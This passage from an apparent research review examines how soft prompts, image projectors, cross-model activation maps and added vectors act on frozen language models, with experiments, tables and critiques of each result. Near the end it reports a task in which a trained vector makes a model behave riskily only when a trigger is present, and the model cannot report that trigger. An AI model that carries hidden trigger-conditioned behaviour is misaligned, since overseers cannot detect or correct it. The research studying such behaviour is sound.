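The second target was a mixture of two coins, with biases 0.2 and 0.8. Each sequence came from one of them, chosen with equal probability, and the model's input didn't indicate which. Both biases had occurred in pretraining. The best predictor starts at 0.5 and quickly moves toward the bias of the coin in use. After four heads and one tail, the odds favour the 0.8 coin by 64 to 1, and the predicted probability of heads is 0.79. The pretrained rule gives 5/7, or 0.71, because it still gives weight to every other bias.

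Ordinary flips can't correct this. A prefix of three heads and three tails makes the model more confident that the coin is fair, so its prediction after the same five flips falls to 8/13, or 0.62. A prefix of six heads helps if the coin is the 0.8 one and misleads the model if it isn't. More generally, after k heads in n flips, the model's belief in a bias θ is proportional to

θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

which has a single peak, at k/n. The mixture requires two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, and no choice of k and n produces them. The result depends on the pretraining data. If the model had met only coins of two biases placed evenly around a half, a balanced prefix would leave both equally likely.

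This proof covers only sequences of real flips. A soft prompt isn't one, so it could in principle put the network into a state that no sequence of flips would produce. In the experiment, soft prompts improved predictions for the mixture but never made them optimal, and increasing their length from 6 vectors to 25 hardly helped. Full weight tuning and LoRA both made the transformer optimal. Tuning only some of the embedding weights made the LSTM optimal in two of the variants.

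Genewein and colleagues take this as support for the Bayesian account, in which a prompt can select one task that the model has learned but can't make it predict according to a particular combination of tasks. The result also fits a limit in the later layers, since the pretrained network had learned to respond to a running estimate of one bias and had not learned to use a representation of "0.2 or 0.8, but nothing between". Tuning the weights could build such a representation and the means to use it.

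### Prompts for untrained networks

Genewein and colleagues also gave soft prompts to a transformer with random weights. Six trained vectors brought its predictions close to the best possible for coins of every bias and did nearly as well for the two-coin mixture. Ordinary tokens in the same positions had little effect.

The Bayesian account may not fully explain the result for the mixture. A random network has no learned prior over coins, yet its soft prompt also fell short of optimal. Part of the pretrained model's shortfall might come from something else, such as the limited effect six vectors can have on a network with one attention layer.

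The random layers could respond usefully to inputs they had never been trained to handle, but only because tuning on 256,000 sequences fitted the vectors to the fixed weights. This is the exception to the earlier claim about readers.

A fit found this way may not hold for sequences longer than those used in tuning. The random transformer's predictions got worse rapidly after 50 flips, the length of the tuning sequences, while the pretrained transformer's predictions stayed close to optimal for a single coin up to 200 flips. The pretrained network had already learned to process longer sequences, and prompt tuning could build on that.

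The coin task is also unusually easy for a random transformer. With random weights, an attention head probably spreads its attention fairly evenly, so its output already reflects the proportion of coin flips that came up heads, and the prompt only has to adjust how this proportion affects the prediction. The same method had very little effect on a random LSTM. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used trained prefixes to test what information GPT-2 encodes, and on a GPT-2 with random weights the prefixes scored barely better than always guessing the most common answer. For language, most of what a prefix achieves seems to depend on readout mechanisms learned during pretraining.

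### How much one vector can hold

Judging by bit counts alone, capacity rarely limits what a soft prompt can do. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so the vector could in principle specify any text of up to about 4,400 tokens, though a network may not be able to decode that much. Petrov and colleagues prove that a specially designed transformer can produce any text of a given length from a single suitable input vector. They also tested the pretrained LLaMA-7B, where using each of its 32,000 ordinary tokens alone as a prompt produced 24,426 different continuations. By varying a single vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations without exhausting the possibilities. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Meyer and others that puts an upper limit on how much new information a prompt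 can add.

Researchers have trained a single vector to make a frozen model recite a long text word for word. This measures how much text a vector can make the model produce, not whether the vector has the same meaning as the text. A vector trained to make the model recite an article about Velloria might do nothing useful in the prompt "The capital of Velloria is", even if the article names the capital. To test for meaning, an experimenter would put the vector in a question about the article and require an immediate answer, as in the two-hop tests.

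A translation experiment by Petrov and colleagues separates storage from readability more directly. They trained a small transformer to translate 4,921 English words into German, then tried to make it translate the same words into Spanish. A prefix of 66 vectors, with 67,584 trainable parameters, reached 0.18% accuracy, which corresponds to the few words spelled the same in English and Spanish. LoRA reached 94.8% with 66,780 trainable parameters and half as many training steps. Both methods had about the same capacity to store the vocabulary, but the frozen layers had learned to produce German from English spellings and could not look up Spanish words in a prefix.

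## Giving a frozen language model images or another model's activations

An ordinary soft prompt is the same for every input, but a second network can produce a new one for each. Researchers first gave images to text-only language models this way. An image encoder, a network trained on pictures, turns an image into one or more vectors, often one for each small patch. A projector, which can be as simple as one trained matrix, then converts these vectors to the size of the language model's word embeddings.

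If v₁, …, vₖ are the encoder's outputs and W is the projector, the language model receives

s₁ = Wv₁, …, sₖ = Wvₖ,

followed by the embeddings of any text. To train W, the experimenter collects images with captions y and maximizes log P(y | s₁, …, sₖ). As with a soft prompt, the gradient passes back through the frozen layers, so training fits the projector to the model's existing readers.

### Two early systems

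In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder from scratch on about three million captioned images. The encoder's final linear map produced two vectors per image. They kept the 7-billion-parameter language model fixed and called the system Frozen. They tested it on questions about images, although they had trained it only on captions.

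| Accuracy on the VQAv2 question set | No examples in the prompt | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |
| Same system trained with blacked-out images | 26.2% | 33.5% | 33.3% |
| Language model fine-tuned as well | 24.0% | 28.2% | 29.2% |

The images added only 2 to 5 percentage points, because a language model can often guess a plausible answer from the question alone.

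A harder test used questions that need outside knowledge. The training captions had general words like "person" in place of names, so facts about named people and things had to come from the language model's own pretraining. In one selected example, the system was shown an airplane and answered that the Wright brothers had invented it. This resembles a two-hop question with the airplane as the bridge entity, so a right answer suggests that the model used the image vectors in a further step of reasoning. With four examples, Frozen answered 12.6% of such questions correctly, compared with 6.6% for a version with a much smaller language model. These scores are low, and with one example the lead over the blacked-out version was small (9.7% against 7.2%).

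In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) froze the image encoder as well as the language model, GPT-J, and trained only a single matrix between them. They call this method LiMBeR. They compared three encoders that had learned from different amounts of language. CLIP had learned to match images with captions, and NF-ResNet-50 to sort images into named classes. BEIT had learned from images alone, by filling in hidden parts. The caption score in the table, CIDEr-D, measures overlap with captions written by people.

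| Encoder | Caption score (COCO images) | VQA accuracy, four examples | Animals named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.9 | 40.3% | 59% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | 36.2 | 39.2% | 43% |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 31.7% | 13% |
| NF-ResNet-50 with random weights | 4.8 | 37.4% | 0.4% |
| No image | | 37.0% | |

GPT-J answered questions less accurately with BEIT's vectors than with no image, but it wasn't ignoring them. When a caption based on BEIT's vectors named the wrong animal, that animal was about as closely related to the right one as the wrong animals in captions based on CLIP's vectors were. For example, GPT-J might write "rabbit" for a squirrel, which is a misreading in the sense used earlier.

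The encoder seems to be responsible for much of this. Probes usually distinguished fine categories less well on BEIT's outputs than on those of the other two encoders. When Merullo and colleagues used a version of BEIT fine-tuned to classify images, the caption score rose to 51.0 with the same frozen GPT-J. GPT-J could therefore use BEIT's vectors much better once they separated things that have different names.

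### Where image vectors become readable

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) tested the simplest explanation for these results, that the projector maps each image patch close to the embedding of a relevant word, such as "dog" for a patch showing a dog. Using LiMBeR with BEIT and GPT-J, they looked up the five tokens nearest to each projected vector and scored how well those tokens matched the image. The projected vectors scored 19.17 and random vectors 19.22, while nouns from human captions scored 27.89. By this measure, the projector's output was no closer to relevant words than random vectors were.

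They then looked for MLP units inside GPT-J that translate image input into words. For each image, they estimated every unit's contribution to the first noun of the caption by multiplying the unit's activation by the gradient of the noun's score. They kept the top 100 units and applied the logit lens to each unit's output vector. One unit in layer 14 is active on images of horses, and its output raises the scores of words like "horses", "racing" and "ponies". About half of the top units gave mostly real words, and those words matched the images nearly as well as GPT-J's own captions did (23.43 against 23.62). Words paired with the wrong images scored 21.74. Most of the top-scoring units were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

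Removing 6,400 of the highest-scoring units, about 1.4% of the model's total, cut the noun's probability by 80% on average, while removing random units had little effect. Some drop was expected, because the researchers had ranked the units by their estimated effect on that noun. But the experiment shows that the caption depends on a small fraction of units in a network never trained on images.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) place the change later. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, they connected CLIP to a frozen Gemma-2-2b-it with one linear map and examined the activations at image positions with sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma's text activations. If an image vector is made of the same features as text, the autoencoder should reconstruct it accurately, it should need only a few features to do so, and the descriptions of those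 features should match the picture. All three measures levelled off around layer 18 of 26. They conclude that image vectors are misaligned with the model's language features in earlier layers.

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found meaningful matches from the first layer. They argue that earlier work compared image vectors with the wrong things. They ran nearly three million short image descriptions through each language model and stored each word's state at eight depths. For each image vector, they found the five most similar stored states at any depth. Their main experiments combined three frozen language models with three encoders and trained only a small projector for each pair.

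GPT-5 judged whether any of the five words fitted the image. Across 15 vision-language models, including some off-the-shelf ones, it accepted 68% of the image vectors. It accepted 32% when the vectors were compared with input embeddings and 24% when they were read with the logit lens. Image vectors in the earliest layers mostly resembled text vectors from layers 8 to 16, a pattern Krojer and colleagues call the "Mid-Layer Leap".

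| Study | Image vectors compared with | Where they match language |
|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | Input embeddings of words | No match at the input; translating units mostly in layers 5–10 of 28 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Text features of the same layer | Around layer 18 of 26 |
| Krojer and colleagues | Words in context, from any layer | From the input onwards, mostly with text from layers 8–16 |

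These results can be reconciled. Early layers build a word's meaning in context from its tokens, as in the "palatable" example, but an image encoder has already done comparable processing. Its projected vectors could therefore enter the language model resembling text representations from a third of the way through the network. That would explain why the first two studies found them far from every input embedding and a poor fit for the early layers' text features. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) supports part of this account. At layer 0, an image patch's nearest neighbours are already visually related regions, while text tokens acquire their meaning gradually.

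The 68% figure may be somewhat too high. The stored words all come from image descriptions, so a common word like "sky" has a fair chance of fitting some part of a picture, and the judge also accepted words for things elsewhere in the image. Resemblance also doesn't establish that any later component reads the vector. An experimenter has to intervene to establish that, as Schwettmann and colleagues did.

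In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) blocked attention in three CLIP-based models. CLIP's vectors normally gave the language model semantic information it could read directly. When the vectors contained less context from the rest of the image, the language model largely compensated.

The timing matters for any task that depends on recognizing what is in the image. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites other work by Venhoff and colleagues in which models identified the entities in images too late to recall facts about them. The same problem occurs when a bridge entity appears after its reading window.

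### Visual information that goes unused

Some visual detail is lost before it reaches the language model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) compared the image encoder SigLIP with LLaVA-OneVision's fine-tuned version of it, measured after projection. The original encoder did better on all six probing tasks. The language model's layers refined the information they received, but still did worse than the original encoder on three tasks, all of which involve marking out regions of an image. Within the language model, visual information increased with depth and then fell.

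Other information reaches the language model but doesn't affect its answer. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this explains wrong answers about an object's colour, material or shape. They applied the logit lens to the image positions at every layer and checked whether the right word, such as "red", ranked above its alternatives. A small classifier combined the results across layers to detect whether the evidence was there. The image comes before the question in these models, so the states at image positions can't contain information from the question.

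By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. To allow for false detections, the researchers also ran the classifier on images altered to make the evidence harder to see. Let m be the share of errors in which it finds no evidence, and m₋ the same share for the altered images. The true share of errors with unused evidence is then at least

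1 − m/m₋,

assuming that the classifier's misses on the altered images are a conservative guide to its misses when evidence is really absent. If m were 15% and m₋ were 75%, for example, the bound would be 80%. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

The classifier had an easier task than the model because it received the object's location and a closed list of possible answers. "Encoded" therefore means that someone who knows where to look can recover the colour. In a more convincing follow-up experiment, Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to the object's region, which corrected errors with detected evidence twice as often as errors without it. At least some of those failures came from how the model directed attention, and its later components could read the information when more of it reached them.

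*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) makes a similar claim on weaker evidence. In 83 cases where Qwen3-VL's answer barely responded to a change in the image, probes on the image encoders of six models could distinguish changed from unchanged images with 72% to 79% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Detecting that an image has changed may also be much easier than extracting the information a question asks about, and a probe on the encoder doesn't test what information remains after projection.

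*Seen but Unsaid* cites a 2026 finding by Liao and others that probes, and even successful steering, can overstate how much a model relies on an image unless the experimenter also removes the image. This caution applies to many of the comparisons above. Probes at several stages can at least narrow down where a failure occurs. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with probes on the encoder, the projector and the language model's output.

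Spatial layout is a case where the information is present but weak. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (Wang and Gao, 2026) tested two vision-language models on simple scenes of coloured shapes. Probes recovered an object's colour and shape almost perfectly from the language model's activations, but its position only partly. Shuffling the colours changed 41.0% of a model's answers about which objects were closer together or further apart, almost as many as scrambling the positions did (48.6%). Wang and Gao conclude that the model relies on colour instead of layout. But if the questions named objects by colour, as in "the red cube", shuffling the colours would change which objects they referred to, and even a model with perfect spatial knowledge would change some answers.

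The language models in LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL had been trained on images rather than kept frozen, so training a language model doesn't guarantee that it will use the visual information the projector supplies.

### What training the language model adds

The two early studies found little benefit from training the language model. Fine-tuning the language model lowered Frozen's scores, which Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attribute to the small number of captioned images compared with the pretraining text. Merullo and colleagues compared LiMBeR with their own version of MAGMA, which uses the same encoder and language model but also tunes the encoder and adds small trained modules to GPT-J. MAGMA scored lower on COCO captions (47.5 against 54.9) and slightly higher on questions with four examples (41.5% against 40.3%).

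Later models trained on more varied data suggest a larger benefit from training the language model, though the comparisons are less controlled. Venhoff and colleagues trained the linear map for their frozen Gemma on the data used for LLaVA-1.5, whose language model was also trained. On GQA, a set of questions about images, their system scored 39.6% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 62.0%. On POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see absent objects, their system scored 72.6% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 87%. But LLaVA-1.5 has 7 billion parameters and their Gemma has about 2 billion, so size could explain some of the difference. The original LLaVA, which also has 7 billion parameters and a fine-tuned language model, scored only 69.2% on POPE.

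A clean comparison would use the same language model, encoder and data, and vary only whether the language model is frozen. Even a before-and-after comparison is hard to do with published models. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) needed a language model's weights from before and after visual training, which limited it to the Qwen-VL, Pixtral and LLaVA families.

Wang and Gao have a better-controlled result on a narrower question. They fine-tuned their models for 500 steps on synthetic scenes, with and without an extra loss term,

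E = ½ Σ wᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the language model's state for object i, with the part that reflects its colour and shape removed, and wᵢⱼ is large when objects i and j are close together in the scene. The term pulls the states of neighbouring objects together, so that the activations follow the scene's layout. It improved results on spatial tasks by up to 12.1% over ordinary fine-tuning and other methods. The weights could change during this training, so the improvement may come from a clearer representation, from better readers for it, or from both.

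### A bridge between two language models

A projector can also connect two language models. Zhang and Xin (2026) tried this in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, with Pythia-160M as the sender and Pythia-410M as the receiver. They trained a linear map to predict the receiver's activations from the sender's, both taken two thirds of the way through their model. They scaled all the activations to length one for training. The predictions were close to the real activations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.974.

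They then gave both models the same passage and a question that needed several steps of reasoning, and inserted the translated states into the receiver. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right word or phrase. The table shows results on 396 questions, or 383 for the row with states from other questions.

| States at the receiver's layer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its own, unchanged | 8.8% |
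| Its own, taken out and put back | 8.8% |
| Its own plus the translated states at strength 0.01 | 9.3% |
| Translated states, rescaled to the normal length | 0.8% |
| Translated states from other questions | 0.5% |
| Random vectors of the normal length | 0.0% |

The paper's main conclusion is that the translated states didn't help, but they had little chance to help in this experiment. The receiver already had the whole passage, and the sender was the smaller model, so the sender may have had nothing useful to add. At a strength of 0.01, the added vector was at most about 1% as long as the receiver's own state, so adding it may have had almost no effect. The receiver also answered so few questions correctly that a modest improvement would be hard to detect. When the receiver was given text written by the sender instead of the passage, it scored 8.3%.

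The replacement results are more informative. Putting the receiver's own states back changed nothing, so the procedure did no harm. But replacing them with translated states that pointed in almost the same direction eliminated nearly all of the receiver's accuracy. Before rescaling, the translated states had a length of about 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the receiver's own. Correcting this only raised accuracy from 0.3% to 0.8%. States from the right question were no better than states from other questions, within the variation between runs, so the receiver couldn't use whatever the map had preserved about the question to answer it.

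### Why a close match can be unreadable

A cosine of 0.974 allows a larger error than one might expect. Two vectors of equal length with this cosine differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.974), or about 23% of their length. For states of length 68.7, that is an error of about 16. In Liu's medical exam experiment, a push of 17% of the stream's length changed many answers, and the Pythia replacement introduced its errors throughout the prompt.

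The direction of the error also matters. Suppose the receiver's own state is (10,1,1), the translated state is (10,1,−1), and the reader is r₂ = (0,1,1) from the three-dimensional example. The cosine similarity between the states is 100/102, or about 0.98, but r₂'s output is 2 for the first and 0 for the second. The large first coordinate dominates the similarity but has no effect on r₂'s output, which depends only on the other two coordinates.

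Real networks may well have this problem. A map trained to minimize squared error fits the directions along which activations vary most, because those contribute most to the loss. Guda's scrambling experiments, described earlier, showed that the many low-variance directions together strongly affect a model's predictions. Zhang and Xin report that their map explained 88% of the variance in the normalized activations, but the remaining 12% could include much of what the later layers use.

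The usual training objective for such a map is

L_fit = ‖Ws − h‖²,

where s is the sender's state and h is the receiver's. It penalizes an error equally in every direction. An objective for readability would compare what the receiver does with the two states:

L_use = KL(p(h) ‖ p(Ws)),

where p(h) is the receiver's distribution over the next word with its own state, and p(Ws) is the distribution with the translated state in its place. For a small error e = Ws − h,

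L_use ≈ ½ (Je)ᵀC(Je),

where J is the Jacobian of the later layers, as before, and the matrix C = diag(p) − ppᵀ converts changes in word scores into a change in the distribution. An error in the null space of J costs nothing, while even a short error is expensive if it points along a direction that strongly affects the output. In practice, the experimenter would compute L_use directly by running the receiver, and would sum it over later words.

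This objective teaches the map to reproduce what the receiver would have computed anyway. To convey something new, the experimenter could give the passage only to the sender and train the map to maximize

log P(answer | question, Ws),

with the gradient passing through the frozen receiver. Projectors for images train in the same way on captions. That they work while the Pythia bridge fails is consistent with the importance of the objective, though the experiments also differ in their models, tasks and insertion layers. Zhang and Xin recommend training for the receiver's use of the state but don't test it.

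A better objective might still fail at the same insertion layer, because two thirds of the way through a network is near or past the point where inserted tasks and entities stopped working in the experiments described earlier. If the training questions cover only facts stated in the passage, the map can succeed by raising the score of the right word. A stricter test would use two-hop questions that require one fact from the passage and one available only to the receiver, and would compare the results with those from states the sender computed from a different passage.

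## Building a new concept from features the model already has

Training a soft prompt or a projector amounts to searching for vectors that a frozen model's existing downstream components can use. This suggests that a frozen model can take in only concepts that combine features it already has. Whether this is true matters when choosing between inserting a vector and retraining the network, but in its simplest form the claim doesn't rule out any concept.

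### What counts as a combination

In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a weighted sum of any 4,096 independent directions can equal any vector. So if a model has that many independent features, any inserted vector, even random noise, is a weighted sum of features it already has. Networks also seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, in which case infinitely many weighted sums give the same vector.

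The claim that a new concept can be built from existing features is only meaningful with a further condition. One option is sparsity, which requires the vector to be close to a sum of a few features. Another is that existing readers must respond to the vector as the concept requires, on questions not used to choose it. This second condition makes the claim testable. If no fixed vector generalizes to new questions, but changing the weights on the same training data does, the concept probably wasn't available as a combination of existing features.

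*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the sparse version with directions from the Jacobian lens. The lens assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction based on that direction's average effect on the chance that the model says the word, now or later. There are more of these directions than dimensions, so the researchers combine at most about 25 at a time, with no negative weights. They recorded vectors for various concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approximated each with 16 word directions. The approximation accounted for only 6–7% of a typical vector's variance.

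That small part had most of the effect on the model's answers in one experiment. The model had to think of, say, a sport and then name it, and the researchers swapped its choice for another sport inside the network. Swapping along the sparse parts of the concept vectors put the new sport among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when swapping along the remaining parts at the same strength.

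The 6–7% alone is weak evidence of sparsity, because by a rough calculation the best 16 of 100,000 random directions would account for about 6% of a random vector in 4,096 dimensions. The swaps are more convincing, but they test the model's output, which word directions are the most likely to affect. The other 93% may well be a combination of features that no single word names, so behaviour is the safer criterion.

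### New to the vocabulary or new to the network

A model can already have a concept that people have no word for. In their position paper on new words, Hewitt and colleagues argue that machines and people each have some concepts the other lacks. One of their examples is the chess program AlphaZero, in which Schut and others found concepts that were unfamiliar to human players. They taught these concepts to four top grandmasters. The network was already using the concepts to choose moves, so to insert one, an experimenter only has to find a vector that the network's existing readers respond to.

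A concept is new to the network if no combination of the network's existing features produces the right behaviour. For example, a single new token adds the country name "Velloria" to the vocabulary, but the country's capital is still new to the network because the weights don't contain that fact.

Many concepts fall between these cases because they combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a word like "house" can enter new compounds, such as "houseboat". But "boathouse" has the same two parts, and addition ignores order, so a plain sum of the two feature vectors can't distinguish a home that floats from a shed for boats. The model would need another feature for the role each part plays, or a later computation that works out those roles.

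### Turning "either" into "both"

A fixed vector can change how a model combines two features, provided that some component of the network already reads both. Let r be 1 if the text mentions a house, let s be 1 if it mentions something that floats, and let each be 0 otherwise. Suppose an MLP unit computes ReLU(r + s), where ReLU turns negative values into zero. An experimenter inserts a vector v whose dot product with the unit's input weights is −1.

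| r (house) | s (floats) | Before: ReLU(r + s) | After: ReLU(r + s − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The unit used to fire when either feature was present, and now it fires only when both are. It has become a rough detector for houseboats without any change to the weights.

Now suppose that one unit reads only r, another reads only s, and the network adds their outputs. The total is y(r, s) = f(r) + g(s) for some functions f and g, so

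y(1,1) − y(1,0) − y(0,1) + y(0,0) = 0.

For a detector of "both", this expression must equal 1. Inserting a vector can shift the thresholds inside f and g, but the expression remains zero for any inserted vector. Only a later unit that takes both outputs as input can combine them.

Adding v usually has side effects too, because it shifts every other unit in the layer by that unit's dot product with v. A typical layer has several times as many MLP units as the stream has dimensions, so no choice of v can set all the shifts independently.

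*Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) proves that a wide feedforward network with random, frozen weights can, with high probability, approximate any of a broad class of functions if training adjusts only the biases of its hidden units, which are constants added to their inputs. With enough random units, some will happen to read whichever features a task needs to combine. The theorem seems to avoid the limit on inserted vectors because it allows each bias to be set separately and the network to be as wide as necessary. Inserting v also adds a constant to each unit's input, but these constants all depend on the same d numbers, and the network's width is fixed.

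### Adding function vectors together

The strictest test of composition is to build a vector for a new task out of vectors for old ones, with no training. Todd and colleagues tried this in GPT-J with tasks on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted function vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and giving the capital of the first, then computed

v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy).

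If each vector is the sum of a position part and an operation part, the unwanted parts cancel and leave "last" plus "capital". For the list above, the model should answer "Paris".

| Operation on the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Function vector for the combined task | Sum of other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalize | 91% | 64% | 76% |
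| Capital of a country | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Company that makes a product | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The result for capitals is the most impressive, because a vector that merely favoured capital cities couldn't pick out the right one, and choosing a country at random from a list of five would be right at most 20% of the time. The summed vector also did better than ten examples of the combined task, perhaps because the separate tasks gave cleaner vectors than the combined task, which GPT-J does poorly.

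The failures have more than one cause. For past tenses and plurals, the vector extracted from the combined task did no better than the sum, so the problem seems to be fitting these tasks into a single vector. Adding failed most clearly on French translation, where the sum did worse than the extracted vector. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when one mechanism selects a word and another transforms it, but all eight tasks have that form, including the ones that failed.

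Style vectors are easier to combine. According to Kang and colleagues, some earlier studies of adding steering vectors reported interference and others mild success. Their own combinations, including a language plus conciseness, worked reliably once each vector had its own layer and strength. But a text can be German and short without either property depending on the other, so the model doesn't need to combine them into a new concept.

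*ORBIT* (2026) identifies two reasons why such sums fail. The vectors differ in length, so the longest can dominate, and they overlap. In one set of tone vectors, "concise" and "expert" had a cosine similarity of −0.45, while "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine similarity of 0.46. If every vector has length 1, adding the first pair gives a push of 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 along each direction, and adding the second pair gives 1.46. Dividing the first sum by 0.55 and the second by 1.46 restores a push of 1, so adjusting the strengths can partly correct for overlap between two vectors.

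Overlap also seems to matter when a model combines features on its own. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) found that the angle between the representations of two single steps predicted whether a model would combine them in a multi-step question. Answers were more reliable when the angle was wider. This is a correlation, but the angle takes little compute to check before adding two vectors.

### Fine-tuning that reduces to one vector

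Some fine-tuning does little more than insert a vector. LoRA trains two small matrices, A and B, which change the output for an input x by BAx. In the simplest, rank-one case, this change is b(a·x), which always points along b and varies only in strength. If a·x is nearly the same for every input, the update adds a nearly constant vector. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a more general equivalence between small weight changes and shifts in activations, but notes that it may not hold for large weight changes.

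In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for this in Gemma 3 12B after fine-tuning it on data that implied a conclusion without stating it. In one task, the model learned the distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, then had to name the city. In another, it learned the outputs of a function with a meaningless name, then had to describe the function. In a third, it learned to always choose either the risky option or the safe one in many scenarios, then had to describe its own attitude to risk.

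They trained LoRA on a single layer and recorded the vectors it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the vectors lay along the same line. On the function task, replacing LoRA with a constant vector along that line also worked at early layers, but generalized less well and less consistently. Vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as LoRA on all three tasks. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) likewise recovered LoRA-trained behaviours on new questions with a single vector.

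Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the concept, that circuits for many tasks use this representation, and that training finds a vector that activates it. The hypothesis fits the results, but the tasks favoured it because Tokyo and attitudes to risk are in any large model's pretraining data, and only the codename "City 12345" was new. A function such as 3x + 2 is more likely to require combining several features, since the model may have no single feature for it.

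The trained vectors don't look like a known concept under a new name. For the function task, the researchers compared them with the obvious candidate, the average activation on the function's real name minus the activation on its codename. The trained vectors were no more similar to their own function's candidate than to those of other functions, and training again from a different random start gave a noticeably different vector. As with steering vectors, different vectors can have the same effect, so it would be a mistake to decompose one successful vector into features and treat the list as the concept's definition.

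In a fourth task, the model had to choose riskily when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safely otherwise. A constant vector, added at the last token with or without the trigger, achieved this almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, although the task seems to need more than that. Attention may explain this result. The vector changes the query at the last token, which raises the score of position j by (W_Q v)·kⱼ, where W_Q is the matrix that computes queries and kⱼ is the key at that position. This increase can be large for the trigger and small for everything else. When Wang and colleagues restored the original queries in every layer, the effect disappeared.

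The model still couldn't report that it had such a trigger. With either the vector or LoRA, it scored below the original model on that test. It had learned the conditional behaviour without a concept of the trigger that it could use to answer other questions.

### Small vectors that improve reasoning

Reinforcement learning on maths problems is a harder case because it improves long chains of reasoning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze four models and trained only one added vector per layer, rewarding correct final answers. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

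| What they trained | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6% | 29.3% | 1.1% | 66.0% |
| One vector per layer | 73.8% | 79.9% | 70.4% | 87.2% |
| LoRA | 76.5% | 85.4% | 74.2% | 85.4% |
| All weights | 78.9% | 86.5% | 76.5% | 87.2% |

The vectors recovered most of the gain in every model and all of it in one. The starting scores make that gain look larger than it was, because an answer counted only if the model put it in a particular kind of box. Some of the improvement probably came from learning this format.

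Sinii and colleagues take the results as evidence that the models already had the reasoning skills, under the working assumption that a vector can only amplify existing features. The experiment can't test that assumption, which is also too strong, since the houseboat unit computes a different function after the insertion. The results do show that the frozen weights, with a few thousand added numbers per layer, are enough for most of the improvement.

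Their figures don't quite support their further claim that LoRA always closes the remaining gap. After training on the harder MATH problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 22.1% on them with vectors, 24.3% with LoRA and 27.4% with full training.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, examined what such vectors do by training a single vector at one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 14.3% before training, about 40% with a vector at one of the best middle layers, and 43.8% with all the weights trained. The untrained model's score also rose to 24.8% when it picked its most likely token at each step instead of sampling, so part of the gain from training may come from making the model less random.

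The vector at the last layer, which no later layer could process, reached 29.4%. It mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without the vector, gave about three quarters of the same improvement. Here the vector only raises a word's probability, and the reasoning improves because the model continues from a better opening. The middle-layer vectors do more, but the researchers haven't worked out how. All of these results could occur without the model having acquired a new concept.

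### Tasks that need a new interaction

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, give the best evidence against composition. They propose that a task vector acts like one example, a blend of those in the original prompt. In a simplified transformer, one example pair (x₁, y₁) leads to the prediction

y₁(x₁·x)

for a new input x. Every prediction is then a multiple of y₁. Suppose that the task runs both ways, so that x should give y and y should give x. Both answers have to be multiples of the same vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the rule twice must return x, which means that c² = 1. The vector can therefore handle only copying (y = x) and reversal (y = −x).

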